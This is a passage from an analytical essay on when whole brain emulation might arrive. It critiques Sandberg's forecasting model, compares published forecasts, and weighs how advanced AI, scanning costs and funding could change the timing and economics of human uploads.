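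A large overshoot doesn't require such extreme assumptions, though. In the slower of the roadmap's two trends, computing gets ten times cheaper every 6.4 years. At that rate, waiting 40 years after the first emulation becomes affordable multiplies the number of copies by 1.8 million. An overshoot of a billion would take about 58 years.

### What would change the results

Sandberg describes the model's inputs as guesses and says its predictions should be taken "with a great deal of salt". Several of the inputs now look doubtful, and they push the results in different directions.

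The model draws the dates for scanning and neuroscience independently of the level of detail, although finer levels are harder to scan and coarser ones require more understanding. Accounting for this would delay emulation in both fine-level and coarse-level runs. In more of the fine-level runs, emulation would have to wait for a scanner while computers improved, and the overshoot in the coarse-level runs would be even larger.

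Sandberg's model limits the project's budget for computers but treats scanning as free. The first human connectome might cost about $100 billion at today's prices, a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. If the model included this cost, it would forecast emulation later, and scanning would be the last obstacle much more often.

The serious research in step 4 may also be starting late, since no project yet scans whole mammalian brains on an industrial scale. If it hasn't begun, its start would fall between 2026 and 2044, with an average of 2035 instead of 2029. Scanning and neuroscience would then both mature about six years later on average, leaving more time for hardware to improve beforehand.

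Both price datasets predate the boom in AI chips, and newer data would have mixed effects. The median price curve reaches 7.7 × 10²⁶ instructions per second per dollar in 2100. To get there from the estimated price of the El Capitan supercomputer, computing would have to become ten times cheaper every 4.4 years. In the 16 years before El Capitan, a tenfold drop took about 6.5 years. Recent prices for ordinary arithmetic therefore suggest a later and more gradual arrival.

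Spending on AI has the opposite effect, because it has made much bigger computers normal. The median budget in the model is about $32 million. Raising it to $10 billion would buy about 300 times as much computing power and bring the hardware date forward by 16 years at the recent rate. A lack of computing power would then delay the first upload in fewer of the model's runs. In the runs where it still did, the upload would arrive sooner, but at a price few employers could pay.

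There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg says emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, "roughly proteome level simulations". A MIPS is a million instructions per second, so this is 10³³ instructions per second, ten million times the roadmap's estimate for the proteome level. The results stand if only the label is wrong, but if the calculation itself confuses MIPS with single operations, it overstates the computing power needed by a factor of a million. Correcting that would make emulation arrive earlier and failures rarer, and neuroscience would more often be the last obstacle.

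### Other forecasts

Six years before the model, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology trends and investment continued. Participants in the workshop that led to their roadmap favoured levels 4 to 6, nearly the same range as in the model.

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered whether emulation would arrive by 2063. They thought it would require scanning, interpretation, computing, and a simulated body and environment. In their view, the outcome depended most on whether anyone develops tiny probes that record from inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately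 cooperative ends.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, in dendrites, axons and synapses, and that some of it depends on chemicals that spread between cells. He doubts that scans of dead tissue and experiments on neurons in a dish could reveal enough, because complicated systems often behave differently in a living body. He therefore thinks emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes that can follow many kinds of chemicals at once in a working brain.

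This is a good argument for studying living brains, but builders might not need probes throughout the brain they want to upload. They could use probes in animals to learn general rules, then apply those rules to an ordinary scan. If Eth is right, the decisive breakthrough would be a new instrument, and it is hard to predict from trends in computing or microscopy when that would arrive.

Schons gives the most detailed recent estimates, in the essay that accompanies the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. For a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, he expects an accurate emulation in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation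 could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his range for humans to nearly 2100.

Schons doesn't name a level on the ladder, but his list of necessary components includes modulators and wiring that changes with experience, which suggests at least level 5. His forecast is for a generic brain, so even his optimistic date is not a date for the first upload. The Allen Institute also expects fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Its forecast is hardly independent support, since its article quotes Schons and one of the 2025 report's co-authors.

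Some people expect uploads much sooner. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, who thought someone could upload a human brain within five years. He proposed scanning every synapse in a year for less than $100 million, then training transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to interpret the scan. Three and a half years later, nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain, and the estimated cost of a human connectome is about a thousand times his figure.

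At the same workshop, David Dalrymple presented a plan for uploading before advanced AI arrives. In *Rethinking uploading given 10 year AI timelines*, Dalrymple (2023) favors expansion microscopy with glowing labels, which can show the receptors at each synapse, and rejects electron microscopy with ordinary staining. He would also experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of lab-grown brain tissue, and use AI to fill in missing parameters. The online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work* examines his claim that unlimited funding could produce human uploads before 2040.

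| Forecast | Level of detail | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Levels 4 to 6 | Human emulation | Before 2050, if trends and funding hold |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Centred near level 5 | Human emulation in real time | Median 2064, if ever |
| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | Processes inside cells and synapses | Upload with memories and skills | Probably by 2063 |
| McIntyre, 2023 | Every synapse | Upload | By 2028 |
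| Dalrymple, 2023 | Synapses and their receptors | Upload | Before 2040, with unlimited funding |
| Schons, 2026 | Wiring, activity, modulators and learning | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

Most of these forecasts may be too early. Alstott (2014) points out in *Will We Hit a Wall* that emulation depends on a network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only some of them, so they can miss a slow one. Suppose three technologies each have an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2060. The chance that all three are ready by then is 51%. If the forecaster has overlooked two other necessary technologies with the same odds, the chance that all five are ready is 33%.

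### What advanced AI would speed up

AI could invalidate all these dates by doing much of the research. It already traces neurons through images, and PATHFINDER has cut the human checking about 80-fold. Schons says many experts expect software to take over nearly all of this checking soon. He does not expect recordings of every neuron in a mammal's brain that soon, because the obstacle is getting signals out of living tissue.

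The effect on the final date depends on how much of the work is physical. If a project needs P years of laboratory work and D years of analysis and programming, and AI makes the second part s times faster, the total is

T = P + D/s

If half of a 20-year project is laboratory work that AI can't speed up, the project will still take at least ten years, however good the AI. Schons makes this argument without using numbers. He doubts that gains from AI will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps when chemistry limits the speed of many of them.

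Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, says the bottleneck has shifted from collecting data to building and validating models, and that no brain has a validated working model yet. It is creating a shared benchmark from synthetic brain data to test methods for building such models. If the remaining work is mostly computational, AI could shorten it a great deal. AI would help less if modellers mainly lack measurements, which is the 2025 report's view.

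The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the physical steps toward emulation would take if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, already existed and quickly led to superhuman AI. These steps mostly have to happen in order.

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how neurons respond and learn | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
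| Scan a mouse, emulate it and compare it with living mice | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks to months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes weeks |

The total is 7 to 20 months. The post gives about six months as a very optimistic figure and more than a year as more likely.

Scanning a human brain would be a large industrial project. One microscope working at the speed of LICONN, the expansion microscopy method, would need about 900,000 years. Faster microscopes exist, but their resolution is too low for tracing neurons. The post estimates that if engineers could combine their speed with LICONN's resolution, about 16,000 microscopes could finish the scan in a year, with 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers and $1 to 2 billion of microscope parts.

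Scanning in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 of these microscopes. Existing ones cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so the total would be $8 billion to $24 billion. The post's fastest schedule has a budget of about $10 billion, which roughly agrees with this estimate, but someone would have to build the microscopes while the earlier steps were still under way.

The post's boldest assumption concerns the update rules. It uses a neuron model with five compartments but also requires long-term learning, which most other estimates leave out. To find the rules, researchers would stimulate lab-grown neurons, wait, and then destroy them to record how their molecules had changed. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to 10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be needed. The post assumes that people differ mainly in their wiring, so most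 of this work would only have to be done once.

Neurons a few months old may not follow the same rules as neurons that have spent 50 years in a brain. Testing the rules would also be slow. In the post's forecast, emulations run at no more than about five times normal speed, so a learning fault that takes 100 days to develop would take at least 20 days to notice.

The schedule also allows for only one or two rounds of testing on mice. If each round takes two to four months and the builders need ten, this step alone takes 20 to 40 months. The post is convincing that superhuman AI could do decades of research in a few years or less, but a delay of about one year assumes that very little goes wrong.

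### Could emulation come before general AI?

The post puts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which is earlier than almost every date in the table of forecasts. But a deliberate effort might make emulation arrive first. The Foresight Institute held its workshop to explore this, and its report says the strategy works only if AGI isn't too close, a concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly, and doing so creates no new dangers.

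*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that AI-scale funding of hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but that such funding is unlikely and smaller sums would achieve little. Spending on emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and the field is too small to quickly hire and train enough people to use a billion dollars. The post estimates that everything the field achieves before AGI would bring emulation forward by only half a month to three months, because AI would soon redo most of the work.

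That seems too pessimistic about slow biological data. AI can't go back and record how animals' brains change over several years, so researchers who started now could save much more than three months if those recordings turn out to be needed. The post replies that early data may lack the right molecular information. This is a serious risk for a connectome, but less so for a long-term study that also preserves tissue for later analysis.

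Large investments in emulation could also speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would help AI developers long before it produced an upload. According to the LessWrong post, neuroscience now contributes so little to AI that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. If so, spending that amount would do little to help either AI or emulation arrive first.

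### How abrupt an arrival through AI would be

If AI solves interpretation soon, uploads could arrive with little warning but have little economic effect at first. On the post's schedule, a human upload would follow a successful mouse emulation within two to four months, unless the builders tested monkeys in between. But each upload would need about 20,000 H100 chips, which would cost $600 million at $30,000 each, an overshoot of less than 0.002. Under the forecast the post uses, even 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027 could run only 50 uploads.

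An upload's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much per hour as a well-paid professional's, and AI would already do most such work more cheaply. Few employers would pay that much, so demand would come mainly from people who wanted to live on as uploads or who wanted a particular person's judgement.

The number of uploads could still rise quickly. According to the post, a smaller neural network trained to imitate an emulation could probably reproduce a few seconds of its behaviour at moderate cost, but it is much less certain that the imitation would stay faithful over months or years, since training it might require running the original for that long. If it did work, uploads could become cheap without better chips.
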